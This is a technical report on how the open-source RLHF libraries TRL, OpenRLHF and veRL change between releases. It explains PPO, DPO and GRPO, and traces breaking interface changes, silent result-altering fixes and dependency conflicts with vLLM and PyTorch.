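# Maintenance churn and bus factor in open RLHF libraries: TRL, OpenRLHF and veRL

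## The libraries, and what it means for a method to survive in code

TRL, OpenRLHF and veRL are open-source libraries for post-training, the training a language model receives after its initial training on large amounts of text. Post-training turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions, holds a conversation or solves mathematics problems. Much of it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model then trains to score well under those predictions. OpenAI released the first code for RLHF on language models in 2019, according to *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a December 2022 explainer from Hugging Face. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, now maintains TRL.

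The code of all three libraries is public, but their maintainers change it constantly, and a fairly small group of people understands how the parts fit together. Whether a training method stays usable under those conditions depends on what the code has to do, so this section describes that first.

### One RLHF run, step by step

Two stages come before the reinforcement learning. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so a bigger gap in reward means a more lopsided preference.

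The run itself repeats a cycle, which Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HybridFlow*, the paper behind veRL, describe for the most widely used algorithm:

1. The model under training, called the policy or actor, writes an answer to each prompt in a batch. It produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, which is slow. When Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, profiled a model with 7 billion parameters, generation took 80% of the training time. That is why many libraries hand this step to a rollout engine, separate software that does nothing but generate text quickly.
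2. The reward model reads each prompt with its answer and returns a score. For mathematics or programming tasks, a short program that checks the answer can replace it.
3. A frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, computes how probable it would have made the same answer. It writes no answer of its own. The library then subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the reference, so that the policy trains on $r(x,y) - \beta\,[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. Suppose the score is 2.0, the policy's log-probability is −40, the reference's is −55 and $\beta$ is 0.01: the penalty is 0.15 and the policy receives 1.85. Without this term the policy can drift into gibberish that happens to fool the reward model.
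4. The library changes the policy's weights so that answers with better-than-expected scores become more probable. It passes the new weights to the rollout engine and starts on the next batch. For a model with 70 billion parameters, as Sheng and colleagues note, this means moving 140 gigabytes in every cycle.

Judging whether an output is better than expected requires an estimate of what to expect. PPO and GRPO differ mainly in where they get that estimate, and DPO doesn't use the cycle at all.

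### PPO, DPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) predates its use on chatbots. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced it for reinforcement learning in general, with the aim of preventing any one update from changing the policy too much. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and let $A$ be the advantage, the amount by which the outcome beat expectations. PPO maximises

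$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

Hu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2, so making a good token more than 20% more probable in one round doesn't increase the objective any further. This limit resets with each batch, whereas the reference penalty in step 3 always measures distance from the original starting point. The expectation behind $A$ comes from a value model, or critic, which is trained alongside the policy. PPO therefore needs four models: policy, reference, reward and value.

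Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs two, the policy and the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal of high reward with a penalty for drift and worked out which policy would be optimal for a given reward. Turning that equation around expresses the reward through the policy: it equals $\beta \log (\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is an ordinary loss on pairs of answers, with $y_w$ the preferred one and $y_l$ the other:

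$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Training on this loss uses no separate reward model, no value model and no newly sampled answers. The code looks much more like supervised fine-tuning than like the cycle above.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) restores sampling and drops only the value model, which is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, and the group's average score serves as the expected score. If one of four answers to a math problem is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the right answer scores 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. The standard version then divides these differences by the spread of scores within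 the group. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and a penalty for diverging from the reference model, so it needs a policy, a reference model and a source of reward, which may be a learned model or a checking program.

These differences affect how a library is structured. Hugging Face's release post, *TRL v1.0* (2026), traces the reward model through all three methods. It was essential under PPO, became optional under DPO, and returned in the third method, often as a plain checking function. Code written to require a learned reward model in every run would have needed rework twice.

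### Where the three libraries came from and what they stand on

Leandro von Werra started TRL in 2020 in a GitHub repository under his own name. *Welcome to Transformer Reinforcement Learning (trl)*, the version 0.0.2 page on PyPI (the public index from which Python users install packages), describes a small tool that supported one model family, GPT-2, and one algorithm, PPO. The user supplied a query, a response and a reward, and the `PPOTrainer` class updated the model. TRL has since become a general-purpose library with more than 75 methods, and it can run on a single graphics processor (GPU).

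Jian Hu and his collaborators released OpenRLHF in August 2023 to handle larger models. Existing tools, including TRL, placed PPO's four models on the same GPUs, which ran short of memory above roughly 70 billion parameters. OpenRLHF spread the models over different GPUs. People from the OpenRLHF team, ByteDance, Tencent, NetEase and Alibaba wrote the 2024 paper about the library. A later version, *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), puts more emphasis on newcomers and claims a clearer code structure and fewer lines of code than rival frameworks.

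veRL, short for Volcano Engine Reinforcement Learning, is the open-source version of HybridFlow, which researchers at ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong described in 2024. They wanted researchers to be able to rearrange the training cycle without rewriting the distributed computing underneath. One central program sets the order of the steps, while each model manages its own computation across many GPUs. Xibin Wu of ByteDance is an author of both the HybridFlow and the OpenRLHF papers, so the two projects are less separate than their names suggest.

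All three load models through Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model implementations. The rest of the software differs:

| | TRL | OpenRLHF | veRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public | 2020 | August 2023 | 2024 |
| Main purpose | Many methods, simple setup | PPO and its relatives on large models | Flexible, fast reinforcement learning at large scale |
| Training across GPUs | DeepSpeed or FSDP | DeepSpeed | FSDP or Megatron-LM |
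| Rollout engine | vLLM, for some trainers | vLLM | vLLM or SGLang |
| Scheduler | None required | Ray | Ray |

DeepSpeed, FSDP and Megatron-LM use different techniques to split the training of a large model across many GPUs. vLLM and SGLang generate text. Ray assigns and coordinates tasks across machines. Separate teams develop these packages and release them on their own schedules, so updating vLLM can change a user's system even when the veRL code stays the same.

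### The vocabulary of change

A breaking change is a change to a library that makes code written for an earlier version fail or behave differently. In the 2024 OpenRLHF paper, the command that launches a PPO run sets the strength of the reference penalty with `--init_kl_coef` and names the starting model with `--pretrain`. The command on OpenRLHF's current package page launches the same program but uses `--algo.kl.init_coef` and `--actor.model_name_or_path`. Unless the program still accepts the old names, the 2024 command stops before training begins. A changed default value is harder to notice. If maintainers change the default penalty strength, an old command that doesn't set it still runs to the end but trains a somewhat different model.

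Churn is the rate at which a library's interfaces, defaults and internals change between releases. Maintainers commonly soften it with deprecation and semantic versioning. Deprecation is a notice that a feature still works but is due for removal. Semantic versioning is a numbering rule that allows breaking changes to the stable interface only in a new major version, such as 2.0 after 1.x.

Users can also protect themselves by pinning, or recording the exact versions of a library's dependencies (the other software it needs to run) so that the same set can be installed later. veRL's maintainers do something similar for their recipes, the scripts for particular training methods. According to verl's package page, every recipe comes with a file naming the veRL version it is meant for, in some cases down to a single commit, an identified snapshot of the source code. Pinning protects an old experiment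 from later changes, but the experiment also misses later fixes and support for new models and hardware.

The bus factor, or truck factor, is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project without enough knowledge or authority to continue. A project with hundreds of contributors can have a bus factor of one if only one of them can publish releases, or if only one understands how weights move from the training software to the rollout engine.

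### Four grades of survival

The lowest grade of survival is that the code can be installed. PyPI still lists TRL 0.0.2 for download, but a working installation also needs versions of Python, PyTorch and Transformers that are compatible with that release and with each other. The maintainer packaged the release with Python 3.7.

The next requirement is that the code runs, meaning that a training script starts, gets through the cycle and saves a model. Successful installation does not guarantee this. According to veRL's package page, users should avoid the 0.7 releases of vLLM, because bugs in them may exhaust GPU memory or cause unexpected errors, and move to 0.8.2 or later. Someone with a 0.7 release can complete the installation and then lose the run partway through because of a fault outside veRL's own code.

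A third and stricter test is whether the code reproduces the earlier result. Sampling is random, so the test should allow a tolerance rather than require identical weights. Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the supervised model it started from. The PPO model won 63.5% of the comparisons, with a standard error of 3.8 points. A rerun at 60% would be consistent with that result. A rerun at 50% would suggest that PPO had produced no improvement GPT-4 could detect, even though the script had finished without an error. The standard error is about what one would expect from judging only 160 prompts. It doesn't include variation between training runs, so even a careful rerun may not settle whether the code reproduces the result.

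At the highest grade, a newcomer can change the code for a new purpose, for instance by replacing the learned reward with a checking program or by training a kind of model that did not exist when the library was written. Code can reproduce its old results perfectly and still fail here. Sheng and colleagues criticized DeepSpeed-Chat, an earlier RLHF system, for mixing the algorithm with the distributed computing so thoroughly that adding another way of dividing a model among GPUs might have required rewriting the whole system. They were presenting a competing system and may have overstated the problem, but the kind of failure they describe is real.

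The grades usually come in this order, though a method can skip some of them. OpenAI wrote its 2019 code in TensorFlow. Von Werra wrote the first version of TRL in PyTorch, largely following the structure in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* by Ziegler and colleagues, the paper that accompanied OpenAI's code. PPO for language models therefore reached new users through a rewrite. The TensorFlow version did not have to keep running for this to happen, but somebody had to be able to understand it and think a rewrite worth the work.

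That possibility complicates the question of whether published code lets people revive a method after a period in which nobody maintained or used it. Someone returning to a method after five years could install the old release with its old dependencies, if those are still available and run on current hardware. Using the current library may be easier, if the maintainers have kept the method and it still behaves as it did. Otherwise, the remaining option is to rebuild the method from the old source and whatever else its authors wrote down. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), for example, explains the popular algorithms to readers with some quantitative background. Changes to vLLM don't break such a textbook, but nobody can execute it, and neither a book nor a repository necessarily holds the unwritten know-how that its authors relied on to get a run to work.

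## What the release records show: changed interfaces and retired trainers

The release notes for each new version of TRL and veRL open with a few highlights and then list the pull requests (proposed edits to the code) that went into the release. The notes are good evidence that an interface changed, because the people who changed it wrote them, but maintainers announce only the disruptions they notice, so the notes are much weaker evidence that nothing else changed.

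Release notes also don't show how many people had code that stopped working. Download counts give a rough sense of scale. On 31 March 2026, Hugging Face reported 3 million downloads a month for TRL, about 102,000 for veRL and 3,600 for OpenRLHF. But an automated test system can download a package many times a day, while a laboratory that copies the code from GitHub isn't counted. TRL had more than 800 times OpenRLHF's downloads but only about twice its GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark a project. Hugging Face acknowledges that most deployments of TRL are private and that the software built on it is largely invisible.

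### A PPO script from before v0.11

Suppose a researcher wrote a PPO script for TRL 0.10.1 and now wants to run it on the current version. The script follows TRL's original design, in which the researcher's code runs the training loop, scores the answers by any method the researcher chooses, and calls `PPOTrainer` only for the updates.

In v0.11.0, TRL's maintainers deprecated `PPOTrainer` in favour of a new class, `PPOv2Trainer`, to give all of TRL's trainers a consistent interface. They scheduled the old class for removal in v0.12.0 and removed it in that version, after four bug-fix releases. Version 0.12.0 probably came out in November 2024, judging by the dated screenshots in the copy of its release notes on *Trl*, a page run by Safety, a company that scans Python packages for vulnerabilities.

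According to its release notes, TRL v0.12.0 removed the old `PPOTrainer` class and renamed `PPOv2Trainer` to `PPOTrainer`. A researcher who had missed the deprecation notice could still run `from trl import PPOTrainer` without an error, but the script would fail later, when it passed the new class arguments meant for the old one. This was more confusing than an import error, which would have identified the missing class, because an argument error looks like the user's own mistake. The name also became ambiguous in tutorials and forum answers, where readers need to know the TRL version to tell which `PPOTrainer` the writer meant.

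Researchers who had followed the advice in v0.11.0 and switched to `PPOv2Trainer` had to edit their scripts again, because v0.12.0 deprecated that name and scheduled it for removal in the next release. The release notes show the exact one-line edit. They include no similar example for people still using the original class, who had far more to rewrite.

The difference between the two designs looks roughly like this, with TRL's GRPO trainer standing in for the shared interface:

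```python
# Original design: the user's code runs the cycle
for queries in batches:
    responses = generate(model, queries)
    rewards = score(queries, responses)
    # hand all three to PPOTrainer for one update

# Shared interface: the trainer runs the cycle
trainer = GRPOTrainer(model=..., reward_funcs=score, train_dataset=...)
trainer.train()
```

The package page for version 1.11.0 of Hugging Face's *TRL* describes every TRL trainer as a light wrapper around the general trainer in the Transformers library. The user sets everything up in advance and calls `train()` once.

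The original loop therefore has no direct counterpart in the new class. It could run any Python code between updates, such as asking a person for a score or choosing the next prompts based on the last answers. The v0.12.0 notes contain no instructions for moving such a loop into the new `PPOTrainer`. Other TRL trainers still offer much of the same freedom over rewards. `GRPOTrainer` accepts a Python function as its reward and can also connect the model to an environment that responds over several steps. From v0.12.0, online DPO could use a "judge", which picks the better of two answers, in place of a reward model. A researcher who mainly cared about custom rewards can therefore switch algorithms, but one who needs PPO's value model together with a hand-written loop probably has to keep the old version or do a substantial rewrite.

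The new design did prevent some mistakes. In v0.11.0, the maintainers made `PPOv2Trainer` and two other trainers check that the policy and the reference model are different objects. If a user passes the same object for both, the reference changes whenever the policy does, $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is always zero, and the penalty for drift disappears. The check stops a script that could otherwise finish in this state with no sign of an error. This is a breaking change by the definition used here, though users should welcome it.

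Besides changing PPO in v0.12.0, the maintainers renamed the trainers' `tokenizer` argument to `processing_class`. A tokenizer turns text into tokens, and the old name no longer fitted because trainers had begun to accept processors that also handle images. `SFTTrainer` and `DPOTrainer` accepted the old name for one more release. The release notes list no such grace period for the other trainers, so scripts that passed `tokenizer=` to them may have failed immediately after the upgrade.

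PPO then moved again. After the release of v1.0, the front page of Hugging Face's TRL documentation marked `PPOTrainer` as experimental, which means it has a different import path and no promise of stability. The reorganisation also affected veRL, whose developers had to add support for importing TRL's language-model-with-value-head class, a component used for PPO, from TRL 0.29 and later. The package page for TRL 1.11.0 has worked examples for five trainers, none of them PPO, and no announcement that PPO has left experimental status.

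TRL published 57 releases after 0.10.1, up to 1.12.0, the newest version on that page. Over those releases, TRL removed the researcher's class, gave its name to another class, and moved that replacement to the experimental part of the library. PPO stayed available throughout. PyPI still lists 0.10.1, so the old script can run on that version if its dependencies can still be installed.

The effects also reached people who had never written TRL code. LLaMA-Factory, a popular fine-tuning tool, offers PPO only through TRL, according to Hugging Face's comparison of the two. Its developers had to adapt to the new class or keep their users on an old version of TRL.

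### TRL v1.0 and the methods outside its promise

Unsloth and Axolotl, two fine-tuning tools with thousands of users between them, were built directly on TRL's trainers, so they could break the same day TRL's maintainers renamed an argument or changed a default. Hugging Face released TRL v1.0 on 31 March 2026 largely because of such downstream projects. It was the first version to make an explicit commitment to them.

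The commitment covers only the trainers that users import directly from `trl`, which are stable and follow semantic versioning. The package page warns that anything under `trl.experimental` may change or disappear in any release without notice. Hugging Face keeps both in one package because, it argues, researchers publish methods faster than anyone can establish which ones work. In its view, leaving out immature methods would make TRL irrelevant within months, but making every method stable would eventually cause another breaking change for each one that turned out not to work.

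The documentation published after v1.0 sorted 16 trainers as follows:

| | Stable | Experimental |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that generate answers during training | GRPO, RLOO | PPO, Online DPO, Nash-MD, XPO |
| Reward models | Standard reward model | PRM (scores individual reasoning steps) |
| Methods that learn from a fixed dataset | SFT, DPO | KTO, ORPO, CPO, BCO |
| Distillation (a model learns to imitate another) | None | GKD, MiniLLM |

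The promise therefore did not cover eleven of the 16. These include GKD, XPO and Nash-MD, the three new methods that led the announcement of v0.11.0 in 2024, and Online DPO, which the sample code in the v0.12.0 notes imports from the top level of `trl`. Unless the maintainers kept that import path working, anyone who runs the sample on v1.0 gets an error on the import line.

A method moves up according to its usage relative to the effort of maintaining it, so a trainer that is easy to maintain can qualify with fewer users than one that is hard to maintain. Hugging Face gives no threshold for usage or effort, so outsiders can't predict which methods will qualify. It also doesn't explain PPO's position. One plausible reason is that PPO takes more work to maintain than RLOO, which shares most of its code with GRPO by design, while PPO needs a value model that neither of them uses.

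Features that maintainers once promoted can end up neglected. TRL's maintainers listed two extensions of its existing judges among the major changes in v0.12.0. In the v1.0 post, Hugging Face wrote that the general `Judge` interface was never really used because it did not match how people evaluate models. The code was still in the repository, mostly as a leftover.

Hugging Face says the move from the last 0.x version of TRL to v1.0 is minimal because the maintainers deliberately spread the necessary breaking changes over earlier releases. This helps users upgrading from 0.29, but those upgrading from 0.10.1 have to look for breaking changes in the notes of 19 minor versions, from 0.11 to 0.29.

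Since March 2026 the maintainers have published 12 more minor versions and four bug-fix releases, but no version 2.0. Under semantic versioning, this means they have not knowingly broken the stable interface. Finding any accidental breaks would require running v1.0 scripts on 1.12.0.

Two trainers have become stable in that time. KTO, which learns from answers labelled good or bad, was the first candidate Hugging Face named in March, and the 1.11.0 package page imports it from the top level. The same page announces the promotion of `DistillationTrainer`, which trains a model to match a teacher model's full probability distribution over the next token. It was not on the March list of candidates, although GKD, a similar trainer, was listed as a possibility. Users who adopted KTO while it was experimental will have to change an import line, either now or when the experimental import path is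 removed.

In the v1.0 post, Hugging Face also rated TRL "yes" on semantic versioning, and OpenRLHF and veRL "partly". Hugging Face is a competitor of the other two libraries, and it labels these ratings as qualitative judgements. OpenRLHF and veRL both still have version numbers beginning with 0, which by convention means that their developers have not yet promised a stable interface.

### veRL: replacing the parts under the algorithms

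The changes that affected TRL's users were mostly in the classes they called, while veRL's larger changes are in the code that connects training to text generation. veRL users who only edit a configuration file may notice little of this, but those who wrote new components to rearrange the training cycle, as HybridFlow encourages, have to follow the redesign closely.

The release notes for verl's *v0.6.0*, from late 2025, list the library's sharding managers as deprecated and scheduled for removal in the next release. These managers transferred weights between the training software and the rollout engine, which divide a model among GPUs in different ways. Each manager was tied to a particular pair of programs, so adding a new rollout engine meant changing the training side too. The redesign separated training from rollout, and the developers removed the unused managers in v0.7.0, as planned.

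veRL v0.6.0 also introduced a new way of distributing data. veRL's central program calls a function on a whole group of workers, and a dispatch rule determines which worker receives which part of the batch. Earlier versions had a fixed set of rules, some written for one particular way of splitting a model. In the new system, a developer describes the arrangement of GPUs, registers it inside the worker and refers to it by name for each function. The release notes list this as a breaking change but give no date for removing the old rules.

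A third change in the same release affected the mathematics of training. The rollout engine and the training software are different programs, and they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when they hold the same weights. The developers added truncated importance sampling to compensate. It multiplies a token's contribution to the update by

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}},\; C\right),$$

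where $C$ is a cap that prevents a single token from dominating. If the training software gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the rollout engine gave it 0.25, the weight is 1.2. The developers marked this addition as breaking. Before v0.6.0 was out they had replaced it with a more comprehensive version, also marked as breaking, and renamed one of its modes back to an earlier name. In v0.7.0 they reorganised it again under the heading of "rollout correction". A researcher who wanted to describe exactly which correction an experiment used would need the commit, since the version number alone covers only the final state.

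Version 0.7.0 followed around the start of 2026. Its biggest change was removing what the project's blog post on the release (verl, 2026) calls SPMD rollout. SPMD ("single program, multiple data") means that every GPU runs the same program on its own share of a batch. During generation, veRL gave the engine a complete batch and waited for all the answers. This works well when each prompt gets one answer, but badly for agents, models that call tools and wait for results, because each conversation proceeds at its own pace. In version 0.7.0, the engine instead runs as a server that accepts requests one at a time and groups them as they arrive. According to the blog post, the developers also no longer have to make intrusive changes to engines such as vLLM.

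The reasons are good, but users had little time to adjust. The v0.6.0 notes mentioned a move towards server mode. According to verl's change list, in v0.7.0 the developers made server mode the default, deleted the old mode for both vLLM and SGLang, and deprecated the option for choosing between modes. If a custom rollout stopped working after the upgrade from 0.6.1, the user had no setting to restore the old behaviour.

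In v0.8.0, from around May 2026, the developers turned to the training side. verl's notes list these as breaking changes:

- The old FSDP and Megatron workers, which ran training under those two systems, give way to a single interface that covers both.
- `main_ppo.py`, the script that starts a run, now prints a deprecation warning and directs users to `main_ppo_sync.py`.
- `verl/interactions` is deprecated. Only weeks earlier, Hugging Face's comparison had credited veRL with a flexible `BaseInteraction` interface for agents.
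- A sampler for ordering training data by difficulty, a dynamic dataset and a set of tool-use examples are gone.

The old starting script passed all data through the central program, which became a bottleneck once batches included images and video. The new script sends only instructions and descriptions of the data through that program, and a separate component called TransferQueue moves the data itself.

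The roadmap in the 0.7 blog post had already listed much of this, including plans to deprecate the old workers in v0.8 and remove them in v0.9. PyPI now offers 0.9.1. The roadmap doesn't confirm that the files were removed, so anyone whose code imports `fsdp_workers.py` or `megatron_workers.py` should check before upgrading past 0.8.

In January 2026 veRL's maintainers moved its recipes into a separate repository without changing what the code does, at about the time the project itself changed organisation on GitHub. In a fresh copy of veRL, the old recipe folder is empty until the user runs a command given on verl's package page. This affects people trying to reproduce published work. In March 2025 the project announced that the code for reproducing DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm with strong results on competition mathematics, was available in `recipe/dapo`. A reader who downloads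 veRL today will find that code there only after running the command.

The code for vision-language-action models, which control robots, moved twice. It began as a recipe and stayed in the main repository under `verl.experimental` when the other recipes left. In v0.8.0 the developers moved it to its own repository, `verl-vla`. In the same release, they moved the code for training image-generating diffusion models to `verl-omni`. Both projects have had new releases since, so they have not been abandoned, but a user who wants to find or cite the code has to follow it through several places.

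### OpenRLHF's renamed options

OpenRLHF's users work mainly through long commands, and version 0.10.2 made the largest recorded change that breaks them. According to OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options*, this version places every option under a prefix that names the part of the system it controls, such as `--ds` for DeepSpeed, `--vllm` for the rollout engine or `--actor` for the policy. The maintainers removed the old names, so every existing launch script needs editing.

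Running the command from the 2024 OpenRLHF paper now fails before training begins, because it uses `--pretrain`, which OpenRLHF's *Quick Start* gives as an example of an option the program no longer recognises.

This break is still fairly easy for a returning user to handle. The script fails immediately, the error concerns the option that changed, and the documentation has a complete table of old and new names, so a user could convert a script in minutes. TRL's reuse of the name `PPOTrainer` affected fewer lines of code but was harder to diagnose.

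The version number is less helpful. The table covers the move from "0.9.x / early 0.10" to 0.10.2, so the options changed between releases that differ only in their last digit. Users often assume that such releases contain only bug fixes. A team that had recorded its requirement as "OpenRLHF 0.10" could get either set of options depending on when it installed the library.

Some commands on OpenRLHF's package page still include options without a prefix. The main PPO command uses the new style for most options but also includes `--prompt_max_len` and `--generate_max_len`, and the command for training a reward model includes `--chosen_key` and `--rejected_key`. Either OpenRLHF did not rename these options, contrary to its documentation, or the commands fail as printed.

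The page's news list has the opposite problem. The May 2025 entry gives `--train.async_enable` as the option for turning on asynchronous training in version 0.8.0, but that style of name arrived with 0.10.2, about a year later. Somebody evidently updated the old entry to match the current program. The change helps people on the newest version but misleads anyone who installs 0.8.0 to repeat an experiment from that spring.

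The maintainers have replaced much of OpenRLHF's original design. The library first stood out for placing PPO's four models on different GPUs. In version 0.5.8, Hu and colleagues added a "hybrid engine", which lets all the models and vLLM share the same GPUs, and the package page's main example now uses it. In April 2025 they reorganised the source code around a single controlling program. Every run, including plain PPO, now goes through a pipeline built for agents, which treats an ordinary question and answer as a one-turn conversation. The newest addition is Molt, an alternative to DeepSpeed for training very large models. The maintainers say it keeps the same workflow.

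OpenRLHF users still launch PPO with `train_ppo_ray`, as they did in 2024, but most of the code that the command runs has changed since then.

### Counting the breaks

The number of breaking changes depends on how they are counted, and the release records support at least two methods. One is to count the items maintainers list under a heading for breaking changes or deprecations. The other is to count the pull requests that veRL's developers tag BREAKING in the title. The table applies both methods to the releases discussed above. A renamed argument and a rewritten subsystem each count as one change, and the last column gives a change that neither method catches.

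| Release | Year | Under a heading | Tagged BREAKING | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL 0.11.0 | 2024 | 2 | No tags used | Arguments `debug` and `sanity_check` removed |
| TRL 0.12.0 | 2024 | 3, among new features | No tags used | Newer version of Transformers required |
| veRL 0.6.0 | 2025 | 2 | 8 | Option `warmup_style` renamed `lr_scheduler_type` |
| veRL 0.7.0 | 2026 | No such heading | 2 | SPMD rollout removed |
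| veRL 0.8.0 | 2026 | 6 | 6 | Two PPO configuration files merged into one |
| OpenRLHF 0.10.2 | 2026 | 1, affecting every launch script | No tags used | – |

Counted by tag, veRL had eight breaking changes in the one 2025 release covered here and eight across the two from 2026. These are minimums for each year, since they leave out other releases, including 0.9. Tag counts are also a poor measure of disruption, and the tagged changes often differ from those listed under the heading. In v0.6.0, none of the eight tagged titles mentions the sharding managers or the dispatch rules, the two items under the heading. In v0.8.0 both methods give six, but the six entries under the heading cover eight pull requests, two of them untagged. v0.7.0 has the fewest tags of the three releases, but its most disruptive change, the removal of SPMD rollout, is untagged.

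Releases are easier to count than breaking changes. The TRL package page lists 99 versions, an average of about 15 a year since 2020. The pace has risen, with 82 versions from before v1.0 and 17 published from 31 March 2026 onwards. veRL's 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 series all date from 2026. OpenRLHF went from 0.8.0 in May 2025 to 0.10 in April 2026.

Frequent releases are not necessarily disruptive. TRL has released new versions rapidly since v1.0 while promising stability, whereas OpenRLHF broke every launch script in a single small release. Anyone deciding whether to upgrade will learn more from the release notes for the intervening versions than from these totals.

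### Fixes that change the result

The table omits the changes that worry researchers most, which are those that let a script keep running but change the model it produces. Maintainers seldom list these changes as breaking and describe most of them as bug fixes.

In TRL 0.12.0, a contributor fixed a bug in `DPOTrainer` that always set the coefficient of the auxiliary loss to zero during training. In models made of many specialised sub-networks, called experts, this loss term encourages the model to spread its work among them. Users who had asked for the term had been training without it, so after the upgrade their unchanged scripts optimise a different objective. The same contributor fixed this bug in four other trainers. In v0.16.0, as the Safety page shows, the developers corrected how `GRPOTrainer` normalises its loss. That release's list of changes also includes "Updated DPO default values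 for alpha and tau".

veRL has similar entries. In v0.7.0 the developers removed an extra scaling factor from two parts of the training loss. They also changed which log-probabilities vLLM returns by default, from the model's raw values to values that take account of sampling settings such as temperature. Those numbers feed into the importance weights described above, so the new default can alter every update in a run that uses them. The entry appears in the list as a new feature.

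The most striking example is in veRL v0.8.0. veRL can compute rewards using `math_verify`, a program that checks answers to mathematics problems. Its time limit did not work properly inside Ray's worker processes, and scoring failed silently. One contributor disabled the time limit, and another later restored it by a different method. A run on the faulty version could have completed normally while the model received wrong rewards for some of its answers. If a published result depends on that behaviour, a rerun with the fixed version could disagree with the original even if both teams did everything correctly.

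None of this is unusual for young software, and in each case the later version is better. But anyone comparing an old result with a new one needs to know which version produced each. TRL's maintainers addressed this in v0.12.0. When a user uploads a trained model to Hugging Face's site through the trainer, TRL now adds a page that records the starting model, the dataset and the versions of the main dependencies. The `trl env` command prints similar information for bug reports. With these records, a later researcher can at least install the version used for the original result, even if it contains a bug that has since been fixed.

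## How updates to other software break training runs

Hugging Face's example scripts for training Llama 2 with TRL have their own requirements file. As of TRL 0.22, it listed seven packages without specifying versions. Anyone who installs from it gets the newest release of each, including TRL itself, so the scripts can stop working even if nobody has edited them.

Some of these failures stop the run, usually with an error message. Others are silent, and the run finishes but produces a worse model. The only sign may be a reward curve that rises more slowly than it used to.

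### Version conflicts and new hardware

By default, `pip`, Python's standard installer, fetches the newest version of a package that satisfies the stated limits. TRL's main requirements file fixed Transformers at 4.15.0 and the `datasets` package at 1.17.0 but allowed any PyTorch version from 1.4.0 onwards. A fresh installation could therefore combine a Transformers release from 2021 with a PyTorch release from this year, a combination nobody could have tested when TRL's maintainers wrote the file.

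Strict version limits cause the opposite problem, because two packages can require incompatible versions. In *Phase2 Pip Requirements Fails*, a forum post on the competition site AIcrowd, a participant tried to install a PyTorch newer than 2.6 with a vLLM older than 0.8. The error message listed vLLM releases from 0.7.3 back to 0.6.2. Each required exactly PyTorch 2.5.1 or exactly 2.4.0, so none was compatible with the PyTorch version requested.

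vLLM is this strict because it contains GPU code compiled against one particular PyTorch release. A user on vLLM's forum, in *Hard prereq on Torch 2.9.0*, had PyTorch 2.9.1 and couldn't install a vLLM that required 2.9.0. The forum's automated assistant warned that even this small difference could cause errors at run time, and recommended recompiling vLLM against the installed version.

Sometimes the error message names the wrong package. verl's *Upgrading to vLLM >= 0.8* warns that upgrading vLLM directly may change the versions of other packages. The user then sees an import error about `ForkingPickler` missing from PyTorch, but the fix is to install version 0.6.2 of a different package, `tensordict`.

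New hardware can force people to upgrade software they would rather keep. PyTorch and vLLM run on NVIDIA GPUs through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general computation, and an old build may not include machine code that a newer GPU can run. According to the notes for veRL v0.8.0, its maintainers added a separate container image for the GB200, which combines NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs with Arm processors. A laboratory that replaces its machines may have to install a newer CUDA, which requires a newer PyTorch, which in turn requires a newer vLLM. Only after these upgrades can it find out whether its training library works with that version of vLLM.

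### Dependence on vLLM's internals

Most vLLM users load a model once and then generate text with it. Reinforcement learning replaces the model's weights in every cycle, but for years vLLM had no standard way to replace them, so each training library attached its own code to vLLM's workers.

Sample code that the OpenRLHF team published on vLLM's site depends on the order of a list of arguments in PyTorch's internals. The trainer sends the worker a function and this list for rebuilding each block of weights, and the worker overwrites item 6 with the number of its own GPU. If PyTorch's developers moved the GPU number to another position, the worker would overwrite something else.

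veRL's maintainers once went further and asked users to edit vLLM by hand. verl's guide for vLLM 0.7 lists changes to three files inside the installed package: delete a check on the number of processes, change how a worker finds its GPU, and remove a command that clears memory. vLLM's maintainers had already accepted the same edits for later versions. But anyone who wants to rerun an experiment from that period with the stable 0.7 release needs to know about them, and a list of package versions won't record them.

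The guide also shows why people upgraded anyway. Generation in a typical job took 115 seconds with vLLM 0.6.3 and 85 seconds with 0.7.0, or 62 with an optional feature switched on. Since generation takes up most of a training run, few teams would give up that speed for stability.

OpenRLHF's changelogs list many changes made to accommodate vLLM. Version 0.1.10 fixed a bug that made generation hang, which stops a run's progress while the GPUs stay occupied and no error appears. But the fix required a vLLM version below 0.2.7. The next release, 0.2.0, added support for vLLM 0.3.1.

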